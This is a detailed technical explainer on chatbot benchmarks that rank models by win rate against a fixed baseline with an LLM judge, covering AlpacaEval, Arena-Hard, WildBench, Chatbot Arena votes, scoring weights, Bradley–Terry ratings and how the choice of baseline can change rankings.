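# Chatbot benchmarks that score models by win rate against a baseline, with an LLM as judge

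## What a win rate against a baseline is, and the human votes it stands in for

A chatbot benchmark is a fixed set of prompts with a rule for scoring a chatbot's answers. In one popular family, which includes AlpacaEval (2023) and Arena-Hard (2024), a large language model (LLM) acts as the judge. The judge receives a prompt and two answers, one from the model under test, called the candidate, and one from a fixed comparison model, called the baseline. Some papers call the baseline the anchor or reference model. The judge outputs a verdict on which answer is better. The candidate's win rate is the share of prompts on which its answer wins, with a tie counting as half a win, and the leaderboard ranks candidates by win rate. This is a faster and less expensive substitute for having people compare the answers themselves.

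Older benchmarks needed no judge. MMLU, for example, is a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions with an answer key, so a short program can count the correct answers. A request to write a travel post about Hawaii has no answer key. Researchers in machine translation and summarisation long worked around this by having people write a reference answer and measuring how closely the machine's text resembled it. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) points out that this method fails for open-ended requests because it is so hard to collect references that cover all the acceptable answers.

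Tests with an answer key can also miss most of what users notice. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) compares LLaMA-13B, which had no training as an assistant, with Alpaca-13B, the same model after a little training on instructions. Their MMLU scores were almost equal, at 47.0 and 48.1. But on open-ended questions, GPT-4 gave LLaMA-13B's answers an average of 2.61 out of ten and Alpaca-13B's an average of 4.53.

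### The votes in Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, a public website that the research group LMSYS opened in April 2023, collects people's preferences between chatbot answers on a large scale. A visitor types any prompt and sees two answers side by side, labelled Model A and Model B. After any follow-up questions, the visitor picks a winner, calls a tie or rejects both answers as bad. The site reveals which models wrote the answers only after the vote. The platform picks the pair, as *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) notes, so visitors can't vote for a favourite by reputation. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) explains that the site asks for comparisons because a crowd of strangers will not share a grading scale, and a comparison does not require one.

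By January 2024 the site had about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users on more than 50 models, and 77% of the conversations were in English. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) put the number of votes at over three million. The site later became LMArena and then Arena, and Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* lists new models added to the text ranking as late as October 2026.

The Arena ranking became the usual standard for checking automatic benchmarks. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024), which tests panels of LLM judges, treats Arena votes as ground truth. Dubois and colleagues more cautiously call them a "silver standard". They consider the votes the largest public human evaluation, but note that internet users may reward surface features over qualities that are harder to check, such as factual accuracy.

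There is some evidence for that worry. Chiang and colleagues had graduate students re-judge 160 battles between GPT-4-Turbo and weaker models. The students judged blind, could use a search engine, and had three to five minutes for each battle. The site's visitors agreed with these experts 73 to 83% of the time, while the two experts agreed with each other 79 to 90% of the time. The researchers attributed most of the difference to visitors making mistakes or overlooking factual errors. They also expected the voters to be mainly hobbyists and researchers, and their study covered helpfulness but not safety. An automatic benchmark that perfectly reproduced the Arena ranking would have these limits too.

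Human voters also have position biases. In 2026 Arena began to turn some ordinary one-model chats into battles, and found that voters in these battles tended to favour the answer on the left. They also tended to favour models from the same company as the model that had written the earlier replies in the chat. Arena now estimates both effects and removes them from the scores.

### The first LLM judges

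LMSYS's June 2023 post *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* describes human preferences as "notoriously slow and expensive to collect". A developer comparing several versions of a model during training cannot wait for thousands of visitors to vote. The first attempts to use a language model instead of human voters date from the spring of 2023, and their results are now outdated because developers have long since replaced the models involved.

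LMSYS's *Vicuna* (March 2023) introduced a small open chatbot and tested it on 80 questions generated by GPT-4, ten in each of eight categories. GPT-4 then rated the answers out of ten. Vicuna scored 638 points in total, 92% of ChatGPT's 693. In the announcement, LMSYS described the evaluation as "fun and non-scientific". That spring, a Stanford group released *AlpacaFarm* (2023), a simulator for testing methods that learn from human feedback. AlpacaEval began as a metric for developing that simulator and the group's own chatbot, Alpaca. According to Dubois and colleagues, it only later became a public leaderboard on which other developers competed.

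Later work relied on MT-Bench, which Zheng and colleagues at LMSYS published in June 2023, to justify using LLM judges in place of human voters. It consists of 80 questions, each with a follow-up. The researchers collected answers from six models and had 58 people, mostly graduate students, compare them in pairs, which gave about 3,000 votes. GPT-4 agreed with the human vote 85% of the time, slightly more often than two humans agreed with each other (81%). This is the source of the common statement that LLM judges match people "over 80%" of the time.

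The figure covers only cases in which both sides named a winner. With ties included, agreement fell to 66% between GPT-4 and people and 63% between people, compared with 33% for random guessing. Agreement also rose with the gap between the two models, from about 70% for closely matched pairs to nearly 100% for very unequal ones. The judge was therefore least reliable for models close together on a leaderboard, where readers most want to know the order.

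### Three designs and their cost

A benchmark designer can use an LLM judge in three ways. The judge can grade each answer alone, as in the MT-Bench scores on LMSYS's leaderboard. It can compare the answers of every pair of models, which is called a round-robin. Or it can compare every model's answers with those of one baseline.

Grading each answer separately takes few judgments, but Zheng and colleagues warned that it may miss small differences between two models, and that absolute grades are likely to shift more than comparisons do when another model replaces the judge. Comparing every pair of models avoids both problems, but the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of models. Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, compared every pair of 22 models on the 750 prompts of Arena-Hard's second version.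 This made 231 pairs and 173,250 comparisons for each judge. They count 16,500 comparisons for a single baseline, which includes comparing the baseline with itself. Without that match, a single baseline needs 15,750 comparisons, one eleventh as many as comparing every pair.

| Design | Judgements for 22 models on 750 prompts | Extra judgements for a 23rd model |
|---|---|---|
| Grade each answer alone | 16,500 | 750 |
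| Compare every pair | 173,250 | 16,500 |
| Compare each model with one baseline | 15,750 | 750 |

The last column matters most to anyone who maintains a leaderboard. With a fixed baseline, adding a new model takes 750 judgements however many models are already on the list, and nobody has to rerun the old models.

This design never compares two candidate models directly. Ranking them by their results against the baseline therefore assumes transitivity, meaning that if A beats the baseline and the baseline beats B, then A would also beat B.

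### Computing a win rate

The calculation itself is short:

win rate = 100 × (wins + ½ × ties) / number of prompts

Suppose a judge compares a candidate's answers to ten prompts with the baseline's and gives the candidate 6 wins, 1 tie and 3 losses. A tie counts as half a win, so the candidate's win rate is 6.5 / 10 = 65%. The baseline's win rate against the candidate is 35%, and any model's win rate against itself is 50%. A candidate with 3 wins, 7 ties and no losses would also have a win rate of 65%, so the win rate alone doesn't show how often a candidate lost. Some benchmarks replace the three-way verdict with a probability that the candidate's answer is better, and average the probabilities.

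A model's win rate depends on the baseline, the prompts and the judge. With GPT-4-Turbo as judge and 30 prompts per topic, Chiang and colleagues found that GPT-4 had a win rate of 96.7% against Llama-2-70b-chat on programming games in Python, but 53.3% on movie recommendations. The same two models could therefore look far apart or nearly equal, depending on a benchmark's mix of topics. The win rate also varies with the judge. In the battles that the graduate students re-judged, GPT-4-Turbo's win rate against Llama-2-13B was 81.2% by the visitors' votes, 89.4% and 86.9% by the two experts', and 78.8% by the verdicts of a GPT-4 judge.

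A judge's verdict can also depend on the order in which it receives the two answers. Zheng and colleagues tested this by having GPT-3.5 answer each MT-Bench question twice, which produced pairs of very similar quality, and then showing each pair to a judge in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in 65% of cases. Claude-v1, an early Anthropic model, did so in 24%, and in 75% it favoured the first answer. Even people could not always tell such similar answers apart, but the test shows that a single verdict on a close pair can reflect little more than the order of the answers.

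The usual remedy is the position swap, in which the judge sees every pair twice, with the order reversed the second time. Under Zheng and colleagues' strict rule, a candidate wins a prompt only if the judge prefers its answer in both orders, and contradictory verdicts count as a tie. If one of the six wins above turned into a loss after the swap, the record would become 5 wins, 2 ties and 3 losses, and the win rate 60%. Other designers average the two verdicts. Judging every pair twice doubles the cost, so a cheaper method, which AlpacaEval originally used, is to choose the order at random for each prompt and rely on the effect cancelling out over many prompts. The swap removes only the preference for a position. Any preference for length or layout remains, because swapping the answers doesn't change either.

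### From votes to a ranking, and from one ranking to another

Arena's votes come from many different pairings, so no single win rate can summarise them. The site instead fits a Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model that gives every competitor a strength and derives the chance of winning from the difference. If A has strength a and B has strength b, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

A computer searches for the set of strengths that makes the recorded votes most probable. Only differences count, so adding the same amount to every strength changes nothing. Leaderboards usually print the result on the scale of Elo ratings, the system familiar from chess, where one unit of strength equals 400 / ln 10, or about 174 points. For a lead of g points the formula becomes

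P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−g/400))

A lead of 100 points thus means a win chance of about 64%, and a lead of 200 points means about 76%. The 65% win rate from the ten-prompt example corresponds to a lead of about 108 points over the baseline.

Arena at first computed true Elo ratings, which change after every game and so depend on the order of the games. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), a December update, explains the switch to Bradley–Terry. Recent games deserve more weight in chess because players improve and decline, but most language models stay fixed after release, and the site has the full record of votes. The new method gave more stable ratings and treated a tie as half a win and half a loss. In the update's table, GPT-4-Turbo scored 1217 and Llama-2-70B-chat 1069, a gap of 148 points, which implies that voters would prefer GPT-4-Turbo about 70% of the time.

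Researchers check an automatic benchmark against Arena mostly by comparing how the two rank models, and pay less attention to single votes. A judge can disagree with many votes and still produce a similar ranking, because errors that fall evenly on all models tend to cancel out over hundreds of prompts. But a small, steady preference for one style of answer can move a model several places, even if the judge agrees with most votes.

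The common measures of agreement between two rankings are rank correlations, which equal 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones. Suppose human votes rank four models A, B, C, D, and a benchmark ranks them B, A, C, D. Spearman's correlation is 1 − 6S / (n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of models and S is the sum of the squared differences in rank. The differences here are 1, 1, 0 and 0, so S is 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/60, or 0.8. Kendall's correlation is the number of pairs of models that both rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Here the rankings agree on five of the six pairs and disagree on one, so the correlation is (5 − 1) / 6, or about 0.67.

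The same disagreement therefore yields 0.8 on one measure and 0.67 on the other. Dubois and colleagues report Spearman's version and Don-Yehiya and colleagues report Kendall's, so readers cannot compare their figures directly. The values also depend on how many models are ranked. Among 22 models, one swap of neighbours leaves even Kendall's value at 0.99. Both measures ignore the size of the gaps between models, so a benchmark that places two models in the right order receives the same credit whether their win rates differ by one percentage point or by thirty.

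## How AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard and their variants compute the score

The designers of such a benchmark choose the prompts, the baseline, the judge, the form of the verdict, and the rule that turns verdicts into a score. *JudgeArena* (Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues, 2026) lists these choices for AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard and the multilingual m-Arena-Hard. Its software, also called JudgeArena, can run all three with any judge the user picks. The table below adds WildBench, a 2024 benchmark with three baselines. AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard v0.1 and WildBench all use GPT-4 Turbo as the judge but differ in most of the other choices.

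| Benchmark | Prompts | Baseline | Judge | Verdict | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 1 | 805 | text-davinci-003 | GPT-4 | the better answer | share of wins |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 805 | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | probability that the candidate's answer is better | average probability, adjusted for length |
| Arena-Hard v0.1 | 500 | GPT-4 (March 2023) | GPT-4 Turbo | one of five labels, in both orders | weighted share of wins |
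| Arena-Hard v2.0 | 750 | o3-mini for hard prompts, Gemini 2.0 Flash for creative writing | GPT-4.1 or Gemini 2.5 | one of five labels, in both orders | weighted share of wins, adjusted for style |
| m-Arena-Hard v0.1 | 500 in each of 23 languages | Aya Expanse 8B | GPT-4o | the better answer | share of wins |
| m-Arena-Hard v2.0 | 498 in each of 23 languages | varies with the study | GPT-4o | the better answer | share of wins |
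| WildBench | 1,024 | GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama-2-70B-chat | GPT-4 Turbo | one of five labels | average reward between −1 and 1 |

### AlpacaEval: a probability for every prompt

Both versions of AlpacaEval use the same 805 prompts, which Dubois and colleagues describe as representative of what people typed into the public demo of Alpaca. Many are short and easy. In *WildBench*, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2024) cite a request for the capital of Australia and more than 20 requests for recipes. They classify only 6% of the prompts as coding and 3% as mathematics. The average AlpacaEval prompt is 165 characters long, compared with 406 in the first version of Arena-Hard.

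The first version of AlpacaEval compared every candidate with text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model from 2022, and the judge named the better answer. Version 2 made GPT-4 Turbo both the baseline and the judge, and replaced the judge's choice with a probability. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every possible next token. In AlpacaEval 2, the judge replies with a single letter, "m" or "M", each of which stands for one of the two answers. The program uses the probability of each letter instead of the letter the judge wrote.

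Suppose the judge gives a candidate's answers to three prompts probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 of beating the baseline. The average is 0.6, so the win rate is 60%. If the judge had to name a winner each time, the candidate would win two prompts out of three and score 67%. A forced choice loses information because it counts a probability of 0.51 as a full win, while averaging counts it as about half a win, the same as a tie. The benchmark therefore doesn't need a separate label for ties.

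The main figure on AlpacaEval's leaderboard is the length-controlled win rate, an estimate of the win rate the candidate would have if its answers were as long as the baseline's.

### How Arena-Hard selects its prompts

Arena-Hard was designed to have harder prompts, on which strong and weak models would give visibly different answers. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) introduced an automatic procedure to find such prompts among those that visitors had typed into Chatbot Arena. The procedure started with 200,000 prompts and removed duplicates, prompts in languages other than English and multi-turn conversations. An embedding model then converted each prompt into a list of numbers, with similar lists for prompts on similar subjects, and a clustering algorithm grouped the prompts into about 4,000 topics.

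Next, GPT-4 Turbo checked each prompt against seven criteria:

- It asks for a specific output.
- It requires knowledge of a particular field.
- It is complex, with several parts or levels.
- It requires active problem-solving.
- It calls for creativity.
- It demands technical accuracy.
- It relates to a real-world use.

A prompt's quality score is the number of criteria it meets. "Yo, what up my brother" met none, while a request for a program that counts the faces in each frame of a video met all seven. Li and colleagues estimate that labelling all the prompts with GPT-4 Turbo costs about $500. They discarded prompts that scored below six and topics that averaged below five. From the more than 500 topics left, they picked 250 at random and took two prompts from each, for a total of 500. They checked the labels on 200 prompts against the majority vote of three other language models, with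 no human raters, and found 85.6% agreement.

The researchers also tested whether the quality score picks out useful prompts. They drew 50 prompts at each score and had GPT-4 Turbo compare the answers of GPT-4 and Llama-2-70b-chat. GPT-4's lead grew with the quality score, and two other pairs of models showed the same trend. They then compared Arena-Hard with two random samples of 500 Arena prompts. Separability, the share of model pairs whose 95% confidence intervals don't overlap, was 80.5% for Arena-Hard and 74.7% and 76.3% for the random samples. The difference was larger for Spearman's correlation with the human ranking of the models, which was 0.947 for Arena-Hard but 0.647 and 0.725 for the random samples.

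This selection makes the benchmark narrow. When GPT-3.5-Turbo labelled 75,000 Arena prompts, only 17.9% met six or more criteria, so Arena-Hard does not represent most of what visitors asked. Lin and colleagues found that over 57% of Arena-Hard's prompts were about coding and debugging, so a high score on v0.1 largely reflects programming ability. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their criteria may favour technical subjects.

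### The judge's instructions in Arena-Hard

Arena-Hard instructs the judge to write its own answer to the prompt before assessing the other two, because a wrong solution to a technical problem can look as tidy as a right one. The judge then compares both answers with its own and corrects any errors it finds. It also considers whether the answers are helpful, relevant and concise, whether they are creative where the prompt calls for it, and whether they leave out anything important.

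Li and colleagues give an example in which the prompt asks for a folk tune in ABC notation, which represents music as plain text. The judge composed its own melody in D major, discussed the tunes by GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-Turbo, and found GPT-4's slightly better because its structure was more traditional. The same steps are more useful for a mathematics problem, because the judge can check the models' answers against its own solution. But if that solution is wrong, the judge may mark down a correct answer.

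The judge ends its response with one of five labels: the first answer is significantly better, the first is slightly better, the two are about equal, the second is slightly better, or the second is significantly better. It compares every pair in both orders, giving 1,000 judgements for each candidate on 500 prompts. The two judgements on a prompt count separately in the score. If the judge slightly prefers whichever answer comes first, the candidate gets one slight win and one slight loss, which together have the same effect as a tie.

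### How the weights change a score

A strong preference counts for more than a slight one. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, gives the weights: a strong win is worth three times as much as a slight one, and a tie gives each side half a slight win. Written out, the score before any adjustment for style is

score = 100 × (3 × strong wins + slight wins + ½ × ties) / (3 × strong wins + slight wins + ties + slight losses + 3 × strong losses)

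Suppose a candidate has 60 slight wins and 40 strong losses against the baseline. Its win rate by plain counting is 60%. Arena-Hard's rule counts each strong win or loss three times, so the 40 strong losses count as 120 and the candidate's score is 60 / 180, or 33%. A candidate with 40 strong wins and 60 slight losses would score 67%, although it lost most of the comparisons.

A third option is to give the five labels evenly spaced values (0 for a strong loss, then 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, and 1 for a strong win) and take the average. The first candidate's 60 slight wins contribute 45 points and its strong losses contribute nothing, so it scores 45%. Yorke used this spacing for her main analysis of Arena-Hard v2.0 and reached the same conclusions when she repeated the analysis with Arena-Hard's own weights.

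The choice also matters for real models. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena-Hard-Auto* page lists the average verdict for 72 models on Arena-Hard v0.1, using an evenly spaced scale from 0 to 1. The next table compares some of those averages, as percentages, with the scores that the benchmark's designers published.

| Model | Evenly spaced average | Published Arena-Hard score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (January 2024) | 65.4 | 78.0 |
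| Claude 3 Opus | 55.9 | 60.4 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 46.0 | 41.5 |
| Mistral Large (February 2024) | 43.7 | 37.7 |

The baseline scores 50 on both scales, and Arena-Hard's rule moves every other model in the table further from 50. The gap between the first and last rows is about 22 points with even spacing and 40 points in the published scores. These four models stay in the same order, but models with close scores can swap places. Athene-70B, an open model, is about one point ahead of the January 2024 GPT-4 Turbo with even spacing but 0.4 points behind it in the published scores.

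Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) explain in *From Live Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, the post that launched Arena-Hard, that they penalised big losses more heavily because this helped to separate the models' scores. This is reasonable when a big loss means a program that does not run and a slight win means a neater explanation. People still call the result a win rate, but it is no longer the share of prompts on which the judge prefers the candidate. It also depends on how often the judge uses the strong labels, and Claude 3 Opus used them much less often than GPT-4 Turbo did.

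Arena-Hard's program fits a Bradley–Terry model to the weighted judgements of all candidates, then converts each candidate's strength into a win rate against the baseline. Because every comparison has the baseline on one side, the best-fitting strength for a candidate is the one that reproduces its weighted share of wins. Without further adjustments, the model therefore gives the same number as the formula above. It becomes useful once the designers add other variables, such as answer length.

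The program estimates the uncertainty by bootstrapping. It draws new samples from the recorded judgements 100 times and recalculates all the scores each time. For Claude 3 Opus this gave a 95% interval from 57.1 to 62.8. The baseline's score has no interval because it is fixed at 50.0 by definition.

### Arena-Hard v2.0 and its two baselines

The second version of Arena-Hard, from 2025, has 750 prompts in two groups. The 500 hard prompts, 253 on coding and 247 on mathematics, use o3-mini as the baseline, a small OpenAI model trained to reason at length before it answers. The other 250 prompts ask for creative writing and use Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash as the baseline. A score of 50 therefore means parity with a different model in each group. A model that scores 40 on the hard prompts and 60 on creative writing is not necessarily better at creative writing, since the two baselines may differ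 in strength.

According to Yorke, the official setup in Arena-Hard's documentation uses Gemini 2.5 as the judge with style control, an adjustment for length and formatting, but the code uses GPT-4.1 by default. When the settings match, the calculation can be reproduced closely. Yorke had GPT-4.1 judge the hard prompts, applied Arena-Hard's weights and style control, and got 48.0 for the small model GPT-4.1 mini, compared with the published 48.6.

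### One name for several multilingual benchmarks

m-Arena-Hard is a machine translation of Arena-Hard's prompts, which covers 23 languages including English. Its first version uses Aya Expanse 8B, a small multilingual model from the company Cohere, as the baseline and GPT-4o as the judge. OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o, as Lushtaku and colleagues point out, so researchers will lose the means to rerun the benchmark exactly as its designers specified.

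A full run is large. With 500 prompts in 23 languages and both orders, a single candidate needs 23,000 judgements. Researchers often save money by changing the setup, and the results keep the same name:

- *Tower+* (2025), which presents a family of translation models, used five of the languages.
- *mR3* (2025) used version 2.0 with GPT-4.1 mini as the judge. To reduce the cost, the researchers showed each pair only once and always put the baseline's answer, also by GPT-4.1 mini, first. They acknowledge that this gives the baseline an advantage if the judge favours the first position.
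- *CroCo* (2026) reports length-controlled win rates on a version 2.1, with a different baseline for each candidate. It compares EuroLLM-9B with Gemma 3 12B and the smaller aya-3B with Gemma 3 4B.

The last design is reasonable for *CroCo*, which set out to measure how much each model improved with a particular kind of training. EuroLLM-9B has the same baseline before and after the training, so the change in its win rate is meaningful. Its win rate can't be meaningfully compared with aya-3B's, because the two models were measured against different baselines.

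### WildBench: checklists and an average over three baselines

WildBench also uses real conversations, but it tries to keep their original mix of tasks. Lin and colleagues started with a million conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats with OpenAI's models. They removed very short and very long requests, near-duplicates, toxic content and non-English text. Three language models then rated the difficulty of each task, and the team dropped only those that all three rated easy. They sampled 1,500 of the remaining tasks in roughly the original proportions, and human reviewers reduced these to 1,024. Some tasks include up to four earlier turns of the conversation.

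WildBench gives the judge a checklist for each task, whereas Arena-Hard has the judge write its own answer. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus wrote five to ten questions for each checklist, and people reviewed them. For example, one user wanted a poetic essay of more than 1,200 words on the G20 summit, with references to ancient Indian history. The judge uses the checklist to check whether the essay is long enough, uses poetic language and includes the references. This focuses the judge on what the user asked for, but it may give less credit to qualities that aren't on the list.

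The judge then chooses among five labels similar to Arena-Hard's, and WildBench converts them into rewards of +1, +0.5, 0, −0.5 and −1. A strong preference counts twice as much as a slight one, rather than three times. The candidate with 60 slight wins and 40 strong losses would get (60 × 0.5 − 40 × 1) / 100, or −0.10. Zero means parity with the baseline, so the candidate is a little behind, which is equivalent to the 45% from even spacing. WildBench can also turn a slight win into a tie if the winning answer is much longer than the losing one.

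Lin and colleagues considered a single baseline noisy and prone to bias, so they compare each candidate with three models of different strength and average the rewards. This takes 3,072 judgements per candidate, three times as many as with one baseline. Candidates with very different results can also get the same average. For example, rewards of 0, 0.2 and 0.7 against the three baselines average 0.3, the same as a reward of 0.3 against each.

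### Why scores do not carry over from one benchmark to another

Claude 3 Opus had a win rate of 29.0% on AlpacaEval 2 before the adjustment for length, and 60.4% on Arena-Hard v0.1. Both benchmarks used the same version of GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, but they used different baselines. AlpacaEval's was GPT-4 Turbo, and Arena-Hard's was the original GPT-4 of March 2023, which had a win rate of only 22.1% on AlpacaEval. The prompts, the form of the verdict and the weights also differed. Because of these differences, a win rate means little without the benchmark's name and version.

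JudgeArena removes some of these differences. In a test of eight open models, Lushtaku and colleagues used a single judge, Google's Gemma 4 31B, and a single way of scoring for all benchmarks. The judge gives each of the two answers a mark from 0 to 10, and the software turns the marks into a probability:

P(A is better) = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.3 × (mark of A − mark of B)))

Equal marks give a probability of 0.5, a lead of three marks gives 0.71, and a lead of nine gives 0.94. The software can use these probabilities to estimate Elo ratings. To compute a win rate, it counts wins and ties in the usual way. To save time, the researchers showed the judge each pair in one order only. The next table gives the win rates of four of the models.

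| Candidate | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard v0.1 | Arena-Hard v2.0 | m-Arena-Hard v2.0, Polish | m-Arena-Hard v2.0, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.57 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.23 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| Apertus-8B | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.13 |

Qwen3.5-9B, a small model from Alibaba, is well ahead of the baseline on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard v0.1 but level with it on Arena-Hard v2.0. The judge and the weights were the same throughout, so they don't explain the drop from 0.81 on v0.1 to 0.50 on v2.0. The prompts and the baselines both changed, and separating the effect of harder prompts from that of stronger baselines would require running the new prompts with the old baseline, or the old prompts with the new one.

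There is also no simple conversion between columns. From AlpacaEval to Arena-Hard v2.0, Qwen3.5-9B's score falls by 28 percentage points, Olmo-3-7B-Think's by 39 and SmolLM3-3B's by 24. Readers cannot compare the table with the official leaderboards either. Lushtaku and colleagues warn that their marks from 0 to 10 produce different absolute scores from the original protocols, and that results may change between versions of their software. They recommend publishing the software's record of each run, which lists the judge, its instructions and the other settings.

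The two multilingual columns are closer to a controlled comparison, because they use the same judge, the same baseline (Gemini 2.5 Flash) and translations of the same prompts. Qwen3.5-9B still scores 0.41 in Polish and 0.57 in Chinese, or 0.42 and 0.58 when the judge's instructions are also translated into each language. Qwen3.5-9B may write better Chinese than Polish, but the same gap would appear if Gemini 2.5 Flash were weaker in Chinese, or if the judge were stricter with one of the two models in one of the languages.

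## What the mathematics of a win rate allows one to conclude

A leaderboard with a fixed baseline ranks chatbots that the judge never compared with each other. Whether their win rates against the baseline are enough to rank them depends on how the win rates of different pairs are related. The Bradley–Terry model describes the most convenient case.

### When every baseline gives the same order

If a single Bradley–Terry strength per model explains all the verdicts, the stronger of two candidates has the higher expected win rate against any baseline. A benchmark can then rank the two in the wrong order only because of chance in the choice of prompts or in the verdicts.

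The baseline affects the gap between two candidates' win rates. Candidates with strengths of 1 and 0.5 have expected win rates of 73% and 62% against a baseline of strength 0, and 12% and 8% against a baseline of strength 3. The order is the same, but the gap shrinks from 11 percentage points to 4.

The model also predicts the results of comparisons that nobody has run, because A's odds of beating C equal A's odds of beating B times B's odds of beating C. In an example from Zhang and Ranganath (2025), *Preference learning made easy*, A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time. Those odds are 1.5 to 1 and 2.33 to 1, so A's odds against C are 3.5 to 1, a win rate of about 78%. They also prove that, under this model, the candidate with the highest win rate against one baseline has the highest win rate against every baseline.

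A weaker condition, called strong stochastic transitivity, is enough for a leaderboard. It requires that if A beats B at least half the time, and B beats C at least half the time, then A beats C at least as often as the larger of those two rates. Aldous and Kolesnik (2018), in *To stay discovered*, prove that this is equivalent to being able to rank the competitors so that, against any fixed opponent, a higher-ranked competitor never has a lower chance of winning than a lower-ranked one. A benchmark with a fixed baseline needs this second version because it guarantees that changing the baseline never reverses the order of two candidates. According to Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, a broad family of models has this property, provided that results depend only on the difference in strengths and each side gets half of every tie.

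### Cycles and milder violations

The clearest failure is a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. *ELSPR* (2025), which studies inconsistent LLM judges, explains how one can arise when a judge weighs several qualities and each answer is best at a different one. Suppose three answers have these marks, where 3 is the best:

| Answer | Rigour | Vividness | Richness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 1 |
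| B | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| C | 1 | 3 | 2 |

A judge that prefers the answer with the higher mark on two of the three qualities will choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, a cycle in which each verdict is reasonable on its own. *ELSPR* also describes how cycles can form when the differences between answers are too small for the judge to detect reliably, which makes its choices nearly arbitrary.

If three models gave answers like these to every prompt, the ranking would depend entirely on the baseline. With A as the baseline, C has a win rate of 100% and B has 0%, so the order is C, A, B. With B as the baseline the order is A, B, C, and with C it is B, C, A. A round-robin would give each model an average win rate of 50%, which shows that none is best overall. *Modelling intransitivity in pairwise comparisons with application to baseball data* (2021) makes the same point with rock–paper–scissors,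 where the ranking from a Bradley–Terry model can depend on who played whom.

Results against a single baseline cannot reveal a cycle, because the judge never compares the other models with each other. They also cannot test the Bradley–Terry model. Among 22 models there are 231 pairs, and a single baseline gives win rates for only 21 of them. The Bradley–Terry model has 21 adjustable numbers for 22 models, since only differences in strength count. It can therefore fit any set of results against one baseline perfectly, so a perfect fit is no evidence that its underlying assumption is true.

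The choice of baseline can also change the order when there is no cycle. Suppose A beats B 60% of the time, B beats C 90%, and A beats C 70%. The direct comparisons rank the models A, B, C. But with C as the baseline, B has a win rate of 90% and A only 70%, so the leaderboard puts B first. These numbers satisfy ordinary transitivity but violate the strong version, which would require A to beat C at least 90% of the time.

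In practice, violations of this kind can be small. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, report that GPT-4-Turbo had a win rate of 0.50 against GPT-4o, and GPT-4o had a win rate of 0.68 against Claude 3 Opus. If a single strength per model determined win rates, GPT-4-Turbo would also have scored 0.68 against Claude 3 Opus, but it scored 0.72. A benchmark with GPT-4o as the baseline would therefore rate GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o as equal, while one with Claude 3 Opus as the baseline would put GPT-4-Turbo four percentage points ahead.

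Human votes show a related pattern when the models are very similar. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.8 million votes from Chatbot Arena in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*. Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of its 7,797 decisive battles with Llama 3 8B, although the two models' results against shared opponents implied only 60.3%. Between versions of the same model, the logarithm of the odds was 1.37 times what the Bradley–Terry model predicted from the gap in strength. They attribute this to near-copies sharing most of their peculiarities, so that the vote depends on the few details in which one is better.

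This matters for the choice of baseline. Suppose the baseline is an older version of candidate A. A is 0.5 stronger than the baseline, and an unrelated candidate B is 0.6 stronger. B should have a win rate of about 65%, but the multiplier of 1.37 would give A about 66%, which would rank it above B. Correcting for the effect barely changed the order of the Arena leaderboard, but each model there is compared with many others, most of them unrelated. With a single baseline, one relationship affects a candidate's entire score. Bakshi and colleagues measured the multiplier on human votes, so it could differ for an LLM judge.

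### Averaging over topics

Average win rates can also form a cycle even when the judge's verdicts are consistent within each topic, which voting theorists call Condorcet's paradox. If the three columns in the table of marks stood for three equally common topics, and the model with the higher mark on a topic won every prompt in it, no topic would contain a cycle. Yet A would beat B, B would beat C, and C would beat A, each on two-thirds of all prompts.

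The choice of baseline can change the ranking even without a cycle in the averages. Suppose half the prompts ask for writing and half for code, and the Bradley–Terry model holds exactly within each topic. Candidate X has a strength of 2 in writing and 0 in code, while candidate Y has 1 in writing and 1.2 in code. The table compares them with two baselines, one with strengths of 0 in writing and 4 in code, and the other with 4 in writing and 0 in code.

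| Baseline | Candidate | Win rate in writing | Win rate in code | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong at code (0, 4) | X | 88% | 2% | 45% |
| Strong at code (0, 4) | Y | 73% | 6% | 39% |
| Strong at writing (4, 0) | X | 12% | 50% | 31% |
| Strong at writing (4, 0) | Y | 5% | 77% | 41% |

X leads Y by about six points against the first baseline, and Y leads X by about ten against the second. In a direct comparison, Y would win about 52% to 48%. None of these differences is due to chance, so the ranking would still depend on the baseline if more prompts were added in the same proportions.

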